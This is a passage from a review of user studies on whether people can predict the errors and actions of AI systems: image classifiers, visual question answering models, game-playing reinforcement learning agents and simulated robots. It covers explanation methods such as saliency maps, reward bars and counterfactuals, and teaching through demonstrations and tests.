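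Studies of artificial images disagree in a similar way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports eight experiments in which people anticipated a machine's labels for images designed to fool it. In one of them, 200 people saw patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel, and chose between the network's label and another taken at random from the set. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later reported that people agreed with the networks only at chance level when the images looked like television static. People can apparently guess a machine's mistake when the picture looks somewhat like the wrong answer, but static offers no such resemblance.

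### Practice compared with explanations

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested failure prediction directly in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* and found a much larger benefit from practice than the baseball study did. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about a picture. They called their model Vicki and hired 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", paired with 100 different pictures. The first 50 were for practice, and the last 50 were a test with no feedback.

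Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. Always predicting success would have been right 58.3% of the time. Workers who got no feedback during practice were right 62.7% of the time, and those who got feedback after every picture were right about 76% of the time.

That is well above the base rate, but part of the gain may come from workers learning how often Vicki gets a particular question right. Suppose Vicki is right 90% of the time on one question and 30% on another. Always predicting success scores 60% on average. Fifty practice pictures are plenty for a worker to notice that Vicki usually fails at the second question. A worker who notices only that, and always predicts failure on the second question, scores 70% on it, which raises the average to 80%.

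Other workers had to name Vicki's exact answer. For this task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues did report the score for giving the most common answer to each question, which was 31%. Workers without feedback scored 21%. Workers with feedback scored 51%, so they had clearly learned more than the most common answers. For example, they learned that Vicki was bad at counting and based its numbers on the general layout of the scene. This is action prediction, but it is good evidence that 50 examples can teach people a real model's habits.

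Practice may have worked better here because each worker studied one narrow question and saw many failures. At Vicki's average success rate, 50 practice pictures include about 21 errors. Before the last block, participants in the baseball study had seen 12 errors, spread over stadiums, players, baseball cards and other sports.

The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without naming them
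- maps of the parts of the picture and the words of the question that Vicki's attention mechanism weighted most
- Grad-CAM, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer

None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them alongside feedback, only during practice, or only in the test without feedback beforehand. The study split 280 workers among many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. But when the researchers tried the task themselves, they had easily seen patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

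Vicki's answer probabilities contained useful information about its failures. A small network that received the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers predicted success or failure correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple cutoff on Vicki's confidence in its top answer. The explanations available to the workers were apparently a poor way to convey the extra information in the other probabilities.

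Other experiments found that explanations made people better at predicting a classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. Yang and colleagues gave 66 people example pictures from both categories and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer. In the barn photograph, the map showed that the weathervane counted for more than the building. These participants predicted 44% of the errors, up from 33%, and 79% of the correct answers, down from 85%.

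The explanations raise people's overall accuracy only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 36% of the pictures. In the experiment it was wrong on two-thirds of them, and overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 80% of the time, the explanations would lower their accuracy from about 75% to 72%, while always guessing that the classifier is right would score 80%. The explanations could still be useful at lower error rates if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms.

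Folke and colleagues found the same tradeoff with natural adversarial photographs. Their fitted model implies that saliency maps raised a typical participant's success rate on these errors from about 26% to 49%, close to the 50% expected from a coin flip. Example pictures raised it to 35%. On photographs that the classifier got right, maps lowered the success rate from 97% to 95%, and examples lowered it to 88%.

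In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), visual explanations made people's predictions worse even when the classifier was wrong. Workers had to guess which wrong label it had given, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when they saw the explanations. This may not contradict the saliency results. A map that highlights a weathervane can make someone suspect that the classifier is wrong. That suspicion is most of what people needed in the other two experiments, but it doesn't help them work out which mistake the classifier made.

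A heat map can also misrepresent how a classifier decides. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined image classifiers that attribute their decisions to parts of a picture, such as a bird's head. When the researchers painted over a part, existing classifiers still gave it 75% to 95% of its original credit, so the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the picture. Anyone using those explanations to predict errors would have been looking at the wrong region.

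### Current vision models

All the forecasts above concern older networks. Researchers don't appear to have repeated the baseball or Vicki experiments with the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which take both pictures and text as input. Recent studies compare the errors of people and models on the same pictures, which gives some idea of how well projection would work now.

People might be able to guess fairly well which photographs of everyday scenes a model will get wrong. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 questions about pictures to 153 people and 20 models. The models that process the picture and question together, especially the more accurate ones, tended to miss the same questions as people who could study the picture at their own pace. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly after reading the question first and taking as long as they liked, only two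 were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models of this type. Predicting one particular model's failures would be harder, since individual models' errors were scattered over many questions.

Projection would also mislead people about small details, but in the opposite direction from the barn. On one picture, 13 of 14 such models answered correctly, while at most two of five people did under any viewing condition. Kang and colleagues suggest that the target was too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. Someone who couldn't see it would probably expect the model to fail.

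On other tasks, it is still a mistake to assume that what is easy for people is easy for models. *GestaltBench (2026)* tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole image. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap is large. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, which most people would have guessed was the easier task.

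These failures are partly predictable. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models (2026)* trained a small network to estimate, from the picture and question alone, the risk that a leading model would answer wrongly. When given two questions, one of which the model had answered correctly, the network assigned the higher risk to the question the model got wrong about 80% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested how well people could learn to predict these errors from 50 practice questions with feedback, the training that Vicki's workers had.

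## Explaining game-playing agents to people who must predict them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Its developers attach rewards to certain outcomes but don't tell it which moves will earn them, and training adjusts its policy so that it collects more rewards. Researchers often use simple video games to test whether explanations help people understand these agents.

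An agent that acts over time is harder to predict than a classifier because each of its moves changes the situation it faces next, while a classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on the next. Someone who predicts one move correctly may still be wrong about what the agent does three moves later.

Agents also choose moves partly for the rewards they expect later. For each action *a* available in a situation *s*, many agents estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then carry on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. If each move of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value, a reward ten moves away still counts for 35%, and it can outweigh something the onlooker sees on the screen. People seem to understand that agents act for later rewards. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected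 240 explanations people wrote for the behavior of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Most mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as attacking with the soldiers being trained.

### How the explanations are made

Researchers make saliency maps for agents as well as for image classifiers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made them for an agent in a small strategy game. They changed one property of an object in the agent's input, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the agent's predicted reward changed. Objects that caused bigger changes appeared brighter on the map. The map shows that an object matters, but not whether the agent will attack it or leave it alone.

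Reward-decomposition bars show what the agent expects to gain and lose. A single *Q* value hides the trade-offs behind it, so Anderson and colleagues trained their agent to predict six kinds of reward separately, such as the reward for destroying an enemy fort and the penalty for damaging a friendly one. The total is the sum

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *Q*<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*),

where *c* is the kind of reward, and each term becomes one bar on a chart. Suppose that attacking one fort has bars of +120 for harm to enemies and −70 for harm to friends, while attacking another has +80 and −10. The totals are 50 and 70, so the agent attacks the second fort, and the bars show that it gives up some damage to enemies to spare its friends.

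A counterfactual state is an altered picture of the game in which the agent would have moved differently. In an example from *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), a Pac-Man agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. In the altered picture, a nearby ghost is gone and the agent does take that path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. To make these pictures, Huber and colleagues sorted screenshots by the move the agent made in each. They then trained one network to turn, for example, a "left" picture into a "right" picture with as few changes as possible, while another network checked that the result looked real and belonged with the "right" pictures. But when they gave the altered pictures back to their three Pac-Man agents, only 46% to 59% of the pictures produced the intended move.

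A policy summary is a short video of selected moments of play. HIGHLIGHTS, a common method, picks the moments when the *Q* values of the available actions differ most, because a wrong move there would do the most harm. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, added other criteria, including situations the agent rarely encounters and those where its choice of action varies most. Other researchers choose demonstrations specifically to teach people a policy.

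### Better descriptions without better predictions

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. In their game, the agent controls a tank on a map divided into quarters and must attack something in one quarter every turn. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends.

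The participants watched 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. Each time, they saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. All groups but one also saw an explanation of the decision, in the form of saliency maps, reward bars or both. The explanation came after the prediction, so it could only help with later decisions. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored each description by how many of the agent's main principles it contained.

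The group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. The groups that saw only one kind did not do significantly better than the group that saw none. This doesn't prove that people need both, because each group had only about 30 members. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than people who hadn't. The equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

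Reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent's predictions. During training, the agent made random moves that sometimes attacked its friends, and it learned to predict penalties for this. It still predicted those penalties after training, although it no longer attacked friends unless it had no other choice. Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars.

The better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people given no explanation predicted correctly. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing.

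At three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, someone without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both considered the agent's health, then who was friend or enemy, then the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

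A general description of an agent can be correct without being enough to predict what it will do in a particular case. Knowing that an agent weighs its own health against the damage it can do is useful, but to predict its next attack, a person also needs to know how much weight it gives each.

### Counterfactual pictures and the next move

Huber and colleagues tested their counterfactual pictures with three Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards. One earned most by eating ghosts while they were blue and harmless, another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned points for every step it stayed alive. Participants saw five moments from each agent's play and named the object that mattered most to its strategy. They scored one point for each agent whose object they named correctly.

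| Explanation | People | Average score, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual pictures, older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactual pictures, new method | 23 | 1.65 |

Guessing one object at random for each agent would score about 0.6, so people without explanations had learned very little. The counterfactual pictures clearly helped, though the comparison probably overstates their benefit somewhat. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded anyone who never looked at these pictures. That rule could only remove people from the two groups that had them, so it may have left those groups with more careful participants.

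Participants then had to choose which agent should play for them, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. The pictures made no significant difference to these choices. Someone may know what an agent is trying to do without knowing how well it will do it. Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more, although an aggressive agent can score many points from blue ghosts.

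*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested action prediction more directly. Its method searches possible sequences of moves from the current position for a counterfactual, a nearby state that the agent could reach and in which it would choose the other action. The search favours short sequences, moves the agent is likely to make, and results that chance events in the game are unlikely to undo.

In the RACCER study's game, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a small grid, and may have to walk round trees and walls or chop them down. For each of two agents, participants studied ten positions with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten new positions without explanations. The 63 people who had RACCER's explanations predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who had counterfactuals made by Huber and colleagues' method. The difference is statistically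 significant but only about one position in 20.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped. In Gajcin and Dusparic's checks, only 58% of the older method's counterfactuals made the agent act as intended, while all of RACCER's did. People given the less reliable explanations still predicted 71% of the actions, so they had probably learned a good deal just from seeing what the agent did in the practice positions. It would also help to know how often the most common action occurred, since always guessing it might have scored well too.

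When asked which of the two agents would suit a particular aim, the RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time and the other group 59%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Both agents in this study had finished training and played well, so the participants had few failures to predict. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that earlier studies mostly asked people to predict an agent's next action. Action prediction can leave a person unprepared for failure even when the agent is very simple.

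### The frog that won't jump

Sequeira and Gervasio trained such an agent on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river, jumping between floating logs to reach a lily pad. The frog has three lives and loses one if it is hit by a car, falls into the river or uses up its 100 moves. Reaching a lily pad earned 5,000 points. For this agent, they set the penalty for dying in the river at 10,000 points, and the agent learned to stay out of the river altogether.

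When the frog reaches the strip of grass between the road and the river, it never jumps onto a log. An observer who has noticed this habit can safely predict that it won't jump. But a five-second clip of the frog waiting on the grass or dodging a car doesn't look like failure, because a cautious player waiting for a good log would look the same. The failure only becomes clear over a whole run. In 2,000 test games, the frog lost all 6,000 of its lives, 3,604 to cars and 2,396 to the move limit, and never drowned.

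An observer who can predict every move near the river may therefore expect the frog to cross eventually. An observer who realises the frog never will can predict failure every time, but can't easily predict whether a car or the move limit will end a particular life.

Sequeira and Gervasio showed people video summaries of this agent and two others. One of the others played well, while the other could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. They called the agents "players", hoping that participants would take them for people, and asked where in the game each one needed more practice. Theirs is one of the few studies about an agent's weaknesses.

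Viewers misjudged the frog that wouldn't jump, whatever kind of summary they saw. They thought it needed about equal practice in every part of the game, when its main problem was the river. They may also have expected it to jump sooner or later, as a human player would.

The scoring makes this result harder to interpret, because an agent doesn't always lose its lives where it plays badly. Sequeira and Gervasio compared people's answers with where each agent lost its lives, leaving out lives lost to the move limit. This agent never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly said that it needed practice there would have been scored as less accurate.

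For the other two agents, the choice of clips made a large difference. The gap between people's answers and the record of lost lives was measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Clips of rare situations gave a gap of 0.00 for the good player but 0.75 for the overcautious one. Clips mixing rare and common situations gave gaps of 0.01 and 0.04, respectively. Clips of only good moments could make an agent look better than it was, while clips of only bad moments made the good player look worse and hid the differences between the agents.

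Viewers who saw every kind of clip in one video were the least confident, and their judgements were poor overall. Someone choosing clips for a new agent wouldn't know beforehand which mixture would give a fair impression of it.

### Deciding when to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked people when they would take control from an agent. Their explanation shows people the agent's critical states, the situations in which it expects its choice of action to matter most. A state counts as critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

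max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the researchers choose. On an empty motorway, a slight change of speed hardly matters. If the car in front brakes hard, nearly every action except braking is much worse. A passenger who sees what the car treats as critical, and notices that pedestrians outside crossings are missing from the list, has a reason to take over when one steps into the road.

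In an experiment with Pong, 72 people saw either a made-up set of critical states or a statement that the agent won 95% of its games. They then looked at still pictures and said whether they would take over. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in critical states said they would take over in similar ones. Knowing that a moment was dangerous apparently made them want control, even when they had good evidence that the agent could handle it.

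In another experiment, 60 people judged two driving policies, one of which had trained for longer. The less trained policy crashed slightly more often and failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. People who had seen the critical states of both were significantly more willing to take over from the worse one. People who had seen a one-minute video of each policy, or its behaviour at random moments, showed no such difference.

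This is evidence that people can tell a worse policy from a better one, which is useful before deployment, but it doesn't show that participants knew where the worse policy would fail. Huang and colleagues combined the answers for seven risky situations, and the worse policy was known to fail in only some of them. Someone who distrusted it equally in all seven would have produced the same result as someone who picked out the right ones. Participants also judged still pictures, without a moving car or a time limit.

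### Predicting success in unfamiliar rooms

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of failure prediction. The agent had to reach a goal in a simple grid of four connected rooms. An agent that always starts in the same room may never visit some parts of the grid, so videos of its normal play can't show what it would do there. Frost and colleagues stopped the agent partway through a run, steered it somewhere else and let its policy take over again. They call the resulting runs counterfactual trajectories.

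Each participant watched ten videos and then answered ten questions about runs from other starting positions. Some participants chose which of three continuations was the agent's, and others predicted whether the agent would reach the goal.

| Videos shown first | Chose the agent's own behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs through critical states | 15% | 64% |
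| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

Random guessing would get 33% on the first question, and people who had watched ordinary runs did far worse, which suggests that the videos misled them. They had mostly seen the agent succeed from its usual room, while the questions started it in a room from which it usually failed. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Counterfactual trajectories removed most of this error, but people then did little better than chance. Each of these groups had only ten people.

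On the second question, the three groups, of 17 to 21 members each, did not differ significantly. They scored better than a coin toss would, but each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "failure" would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The participants may have caught some failures, but their overall accuracy is no evidence of skill beyond guessing the more common outcome.

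### User studies from 2025

In these earlier experiments, explanations sometimes helped people understand an agent but showed little sign of helping them foresee its failures. User studies published in 2025 mostly fit this pattern, though gains were larger on some narrower tasks.

Towers and colleagues showed 100 people explanations of agents playing Ms. Pacman and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, 28.7% with a written description of the agent's next action, and 34.9% with a forecast of its future rewards. They did best, at 53%, with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training.

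People were often overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 answers were right. One agent was trained to lose a life as quickly as possible, yet the most common answer among people who saw its saliency maps was that it was trying to eat dots. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticises researchers for relying on people's reports of their own confidence or understanding, and these results support that criticism.

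Written explanations have done better at action prediction. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted it again. Explanations that a language model wrote with the study's method made people significantly more accurate than no explanation, and did not differ significantly from human experts' explanations.

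*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closer to testing failure prediction. For some questions, participants saw a map on which a team of agents had failed a task, along with the conditions that had not been met, and then made a prediction about a second map. This explanation led to more accurate answers than a simpler one that left out how the agents depended on one another. It may help because it states the unmet conditions, so people don't have to work them out from a picture or a set of bars.

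Explanations also helped considerably in a study of failures that had already happened. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a game kitchen that never changed. They then moved, removed or blocked an object so that the agent failed or wasted time, and asked 70 people what had changed. Some participants also saw generated pictures of what the kitchen would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. Those who saw the pictures identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't and about 6% for random guessing.

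The hardest cause to identify was the removal of an object that the coffee recipe didn't need. Only 3% of people identified it without the pictures, and 27% with them. An operator is unlikely to foresee this kind of failure, because nothing about the task suggests the object matters. Singh and colleagues think their pictures might help people control what an agent does next, but they did not test this. Their participants knew something had gone wrong and spent about three and a half minutes on each case, while an operator at takeover may have only seconds.

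## Teaching people a robot's policy with examples and tests

Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University built a program that teaches people a robot's policy much as a teacher would. Unlike a video summary, which shows every viewer the same clips and leaves them to work out the rest, the program also tests each person with questions and goes back over whatever they misunderstood.

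*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes the complete teaching loop. The program first shows a few runs that illustrate one trade-off, such as how far the robot will go to avoid mud. It then presents a new layout, designed to look different from the earlier ones, and asks the learner to predict the robot's path. After a wrong answer, the learner sees the correct path and a simpler demonstration of the point they missed, then takes another test. If they fail again, they get more tests with corrections until they succeed. The program then moves on to the next trade-off.

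The robots are simulated and move on small grids. In the taxi example, which Lee and colleagues also call the delivery domain, a robot carries a package to a destination and may pass mud and a recharging station on the way. Participants saw the mud and recharging station as plain coloured shapes, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge of either. They knew which features affected the robot's reward but had to learn how much each one counted.

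### What one detour reveals

The robot's reward is a weighted sum of these features:

*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (mud patches crossed) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (recharges) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × (steps taken).

The true weights are in the ratio −3 : 3.5 : −1, and the robot always takes the path with the highest total. The learner has to infer the weights from the path, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every weight wouldn't change the robot's choices, so a learner can only find the ratios, which are simplest to express in steps.

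Suppose the straight path takes *n* steps and crosses one patch of mud, but the robot goes round the mud, which takes two steps more. If crossing mud costs as much as *m* steps, the straight path costs *n* + *m* and the detour costs *n* + 2. Since the robot chose the detour,

*n* + 2 ≤ *n* + *m*, and therefore *m* ≥ 2.

The learner can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. It might equal the penalty for 2.5 steps or for 50, because the robot would have taken the same detour either way.

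In the next demonstration, a second patch of mud lies beside the first. Going around both would take four extra steps, while the straight path still crosses only one patch. This time the robot goes straight through the mud, so *n* + *m* ≤ *n* + 4, which means *m* is at most 4.

The learner now knows that the penalty for crossing the mud is equivalent to between two and four steps. The robot can't move diagonally, so a detour always adds an even number of steps, never three. But a learner whose estimate falls anywhere in that range will still predict correctly whether the robot crosses a single patch. A more exact figure matters only when the trade-off is closer, for instance when the recharging station lies beyond the mud.

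### Choosing the next example

The second demonstration is informative because a learner who has just watched the robot avoid mud in the first may well expect it to make the longer detour too.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) presents a program that finds such examples automatically. The program samples weights the learner might have in mind and computes the path each would imply in every available layout. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the learner's possible beliefs.

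An earlier version, in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared the robot's path only with paths that departed from it by a single move and then continued optimally. Some of these alternatives made little sense to people. In the taxi example, one avoided the mud at first but crossed it later, which no set of weights would produce.

The 2024 program also allows for learners who don't learn what a demonstration is meant to teach. It tracks many possible beliefs and estimates how likely the learner is to hold each one. It lowers its estimate for beliefs that contradict a demonstration, without ruling them out, and raises its estimate for beliefs that would explain a wrong test answer.

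The same approach can estimate how hard a test will be. If few of the learner's likely beliefs lead to the right path, most people should get the test wrong. In the 2022 experiment, people predicted 86% of paths correctly on tests rated easy, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. Their confidence fell as the tests got harder, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. A trainer who knows the robot's rewards could use such ratings to find situations that operators are likely to misjudge.

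### Gains from ordering and feedback

Putting the examples in a careful order helped little. The 2021 paper reports two experiments with 162 people in all. In the second, 108 people saw five demonstrations for each of three robots. One group saw them in order of increasing difficulty, another saw them in the reverse order, and a third saw only difficult ones. All three groups did about equally well overall, but on the hard tests, the people who had seen only difficult examples got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who had started with easy ones.

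Simplifying the pictures and changing as little as possible between demonstrations helped more, raising scores on hard tests from 31% to 45%.

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people for the 2022 experiment and analysed the answers of 212. Choosing examples to contradict the learner's likely beliefs raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Overall scores did not improve significantly, and people found this teaching more tiring. Introducing the features gradually made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that the first few examples had differed too much from what people expected, which was a reason to start testing learners along the way.

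Tests with feedback produced a clearer improvement. The 2024 experiment recruited 206 people and analysed 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw the right answers to the ones they got wrong. The third had the full loop, which added extra demonstrations and repeat tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups, so the full loop's advantage didn't come from more teaching material.

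Lee and colleagues scored the final predictions by regret, which is the reward for the robot's path minus the reward for the path the learner predicted. A regret of zero means the learner's path was as good as the robot's. In a follow-up, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) compared the full loop with simply telling people the weights.

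| Teaching | Regret, taxi | Regret, skateboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Weights given as numbers | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| Full loop and numbers | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Average regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone. The middle group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the gain came from the skateboard game, where one step on foot counts for about 0.72 on the table's scale. The average mistake in that game shrank from the equivalent of nearly nine-tenths of a step to a little under half a step.

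The full loop did not significantly raise the share of paths that people got exactly right, so it seems to have made their mistakes smaller but not clearly less frequent. Participants also guessed the weights at the end. They got the signs right, meaning whether each feature raised or lowered the robot's reward, in only 54% of cases. Lee takes this to mean that people probably don't infer rewards in the systematic way the program assumes.

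The people who received only the numerical weights made the worst predictions of any group, even though they rated their understanding of the robot at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 among those taught with the full loop. They may have predicted poorly partly because they went straight from reading the weights to the final test, without seeing the robot move or practising any predictions.

The skateboard game shows why the weights are hard to use. Each step on foot carries a penalty of 1, but the robot can fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty to 0.175 per step. Suppose the goal is five steps away and the skateboard is two steps away in the opposite direction. Fetching the skateboard and picking it up adds a penalty of 3, and riding seven steps to the goal adds about 1.2. The total of 4.2 is less than the penalty of 5 for walking, so the robot should ride. If the skateboard is one step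 further away, the total rises to 5.4 and the robot should walk. A learner who knows every weight still has to do this calculation, and most people would probably judge by eye instead.

### Narayan's test of explanations and wrong examples

In the full loop, learners find out that they were wrong but don't have to say why they expected something else. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that Admoni co-supervised, tried two classroom techniques that make people explain themselves. In one, learners put their reasoning into words, and in the other, they find and correct the mistake in a wrong answer. In earlier research, schoolchildren learning decimals did better on a delayed test if they had corrected wrong answers.

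Narayan taught the taxi and skateboard policies to 39 people. They all saw the same demonstrations and received corrections on their tests, but they didn't get the extra demonstrations and repeat tests of the full loop. Fourteen people only predicted the robot's path in each test. Another 13 also explained their predictions in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

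The wrong paths were based on mistakes that were common in the earlier experiment. One went through mud instead of taking a better, short detour, as someone would expect if they thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps.

Everyone took a test immediately after the lessons, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. In each of six hypotheses, Narayan predicted that the group correcting wrong examples would show the largest effect and the prediction-only group the smallest. The data supported none of them. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large between the groups if the teaching method made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

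| Expected effect of correcting wrong examples | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| More paths predicted exactly right | 0.53 immediately, 0.87 later |
| Lower regret | 0.70 immediately, 0.93 later |
| Better change in the number right between the tests | 0.59 |
| Better change in regret between the tests | 0.23 |
| Higher ratings of how much the practice tests helped | 0.25 |
| More mental effort | 0.35 |

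The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports that the findings suggest both techniques improve retention. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations got more paths right in the delayed test than in the first one, while the prediction-only group got fewer. But with so few people, these differences could easily arise by chance. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group didn't return, more than in the other two groups combined, and if they were the weaker learners, their absence could have raised the group's average. Better retention would explain a smaller decline, but practice on the first test seems a more likely reason for people to improve after a day without any teaching.

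Narayan acknowledges that the sample was small and estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, perhaps 40. The techniques may work, but this experiment was too small to tell. Narayan also says that Lee and colleagues' 2022 experiment showed that ordered lessons improve predictions, but that experiment found no overall gain.

The written explanations give some idea of how people learned. Narayan and a second coder sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning. Fifteen of the 25 people who wrote explanations reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. One said that a detour to the recharging station was "not worth it" because of the extra distance. Others copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task.

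The people who reasoned about costs and rewards did better than most of the others on both tests. But only two people mostly copied what they had seen, and this comparison can't show that the style of reasoning caused the better scores. People who had already worked out the policy would find it easier to explain in terms of costs. The instructions also told everyone which features affected the reward, which may have encouraged them to think that way.

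None of the teaching methods made the skateboard policy easy to predict. Regret was significantly higher for it than for the taxi policy on both tests. People also got fewer skateboard paths exactly right on the first test, but this difference was no longer significant on the delayed test.

### Policies without a list of rewards

These experiments measured how well people predicted the actions of robots that always took the best available path, so there were no failures to predict. A learner who knows such a robot's weights can predict a bad outcome only if the weights lead to one. For example, someone who inferred the rewards of Sequeira and Gervasio's frog from its behaviour could have predicted that it would never cross the river.

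People may find even this kind of failure hard to foresee. In the 2021 experiments, the robots could quit a task that wasn't worth completing. Lee later removed this option because learners found it especially hard to reason about. Lee suspects that people try to work out how a robot will complete its task and don't consider whether it will attempt the task at all. An operator who thinks this way would be slow to expect a robot to give up or never start.

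Policies that imitate demonstrations present a more basic problem, because they aren't trained with a list of rewards. Cowling's robot arm stayed motionless because it was copying its demonstrator's pauses. Someone who assumed it was pursuing a goal might decide that it was saving energy or waiting for the ball to settle, and might then wrongly expect it to start once the ball was still. Inferring rewards from behaviour works only if the behaviour serves some goal reasonably well, and many of a learned policy's failures don't.

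The teaching program also needs a short list of meaningful features and a world small enough that it can go through the possible layouts. The 2021 version of the taxi game had 25,600 possible demonstrations. A robot in a kitchen faces far more situations than any program could list, and the feature that matters may be one nobody thought to include, such as the height of a camera.

Testing people and correcting their predictions doesn't depend on any of this. Workers learned to predict Vicki's failures from practice with feedback, without being told the model's objective. Narayan's way of choosing wrong examples could also be adapted. A trainer could ask operators to predict a series of real runs, find their most common mistakes and show them other runs that contradict those mistakes.

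Some evidence suggests that contrasting examples also help in other settings. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studied how people judge changes in an agent's policy after human feedback. Side-by-side demonstrations chosen to show the differences helped people judge the change more accurately and predict the agent's behaviour more widely. They also countered people's tendency to assume that feedback always improves an agent. Before making such examples for a robot trained by imitation, a trainer would have to run the policy often enough to find its failures, and might have to do so again after every update.

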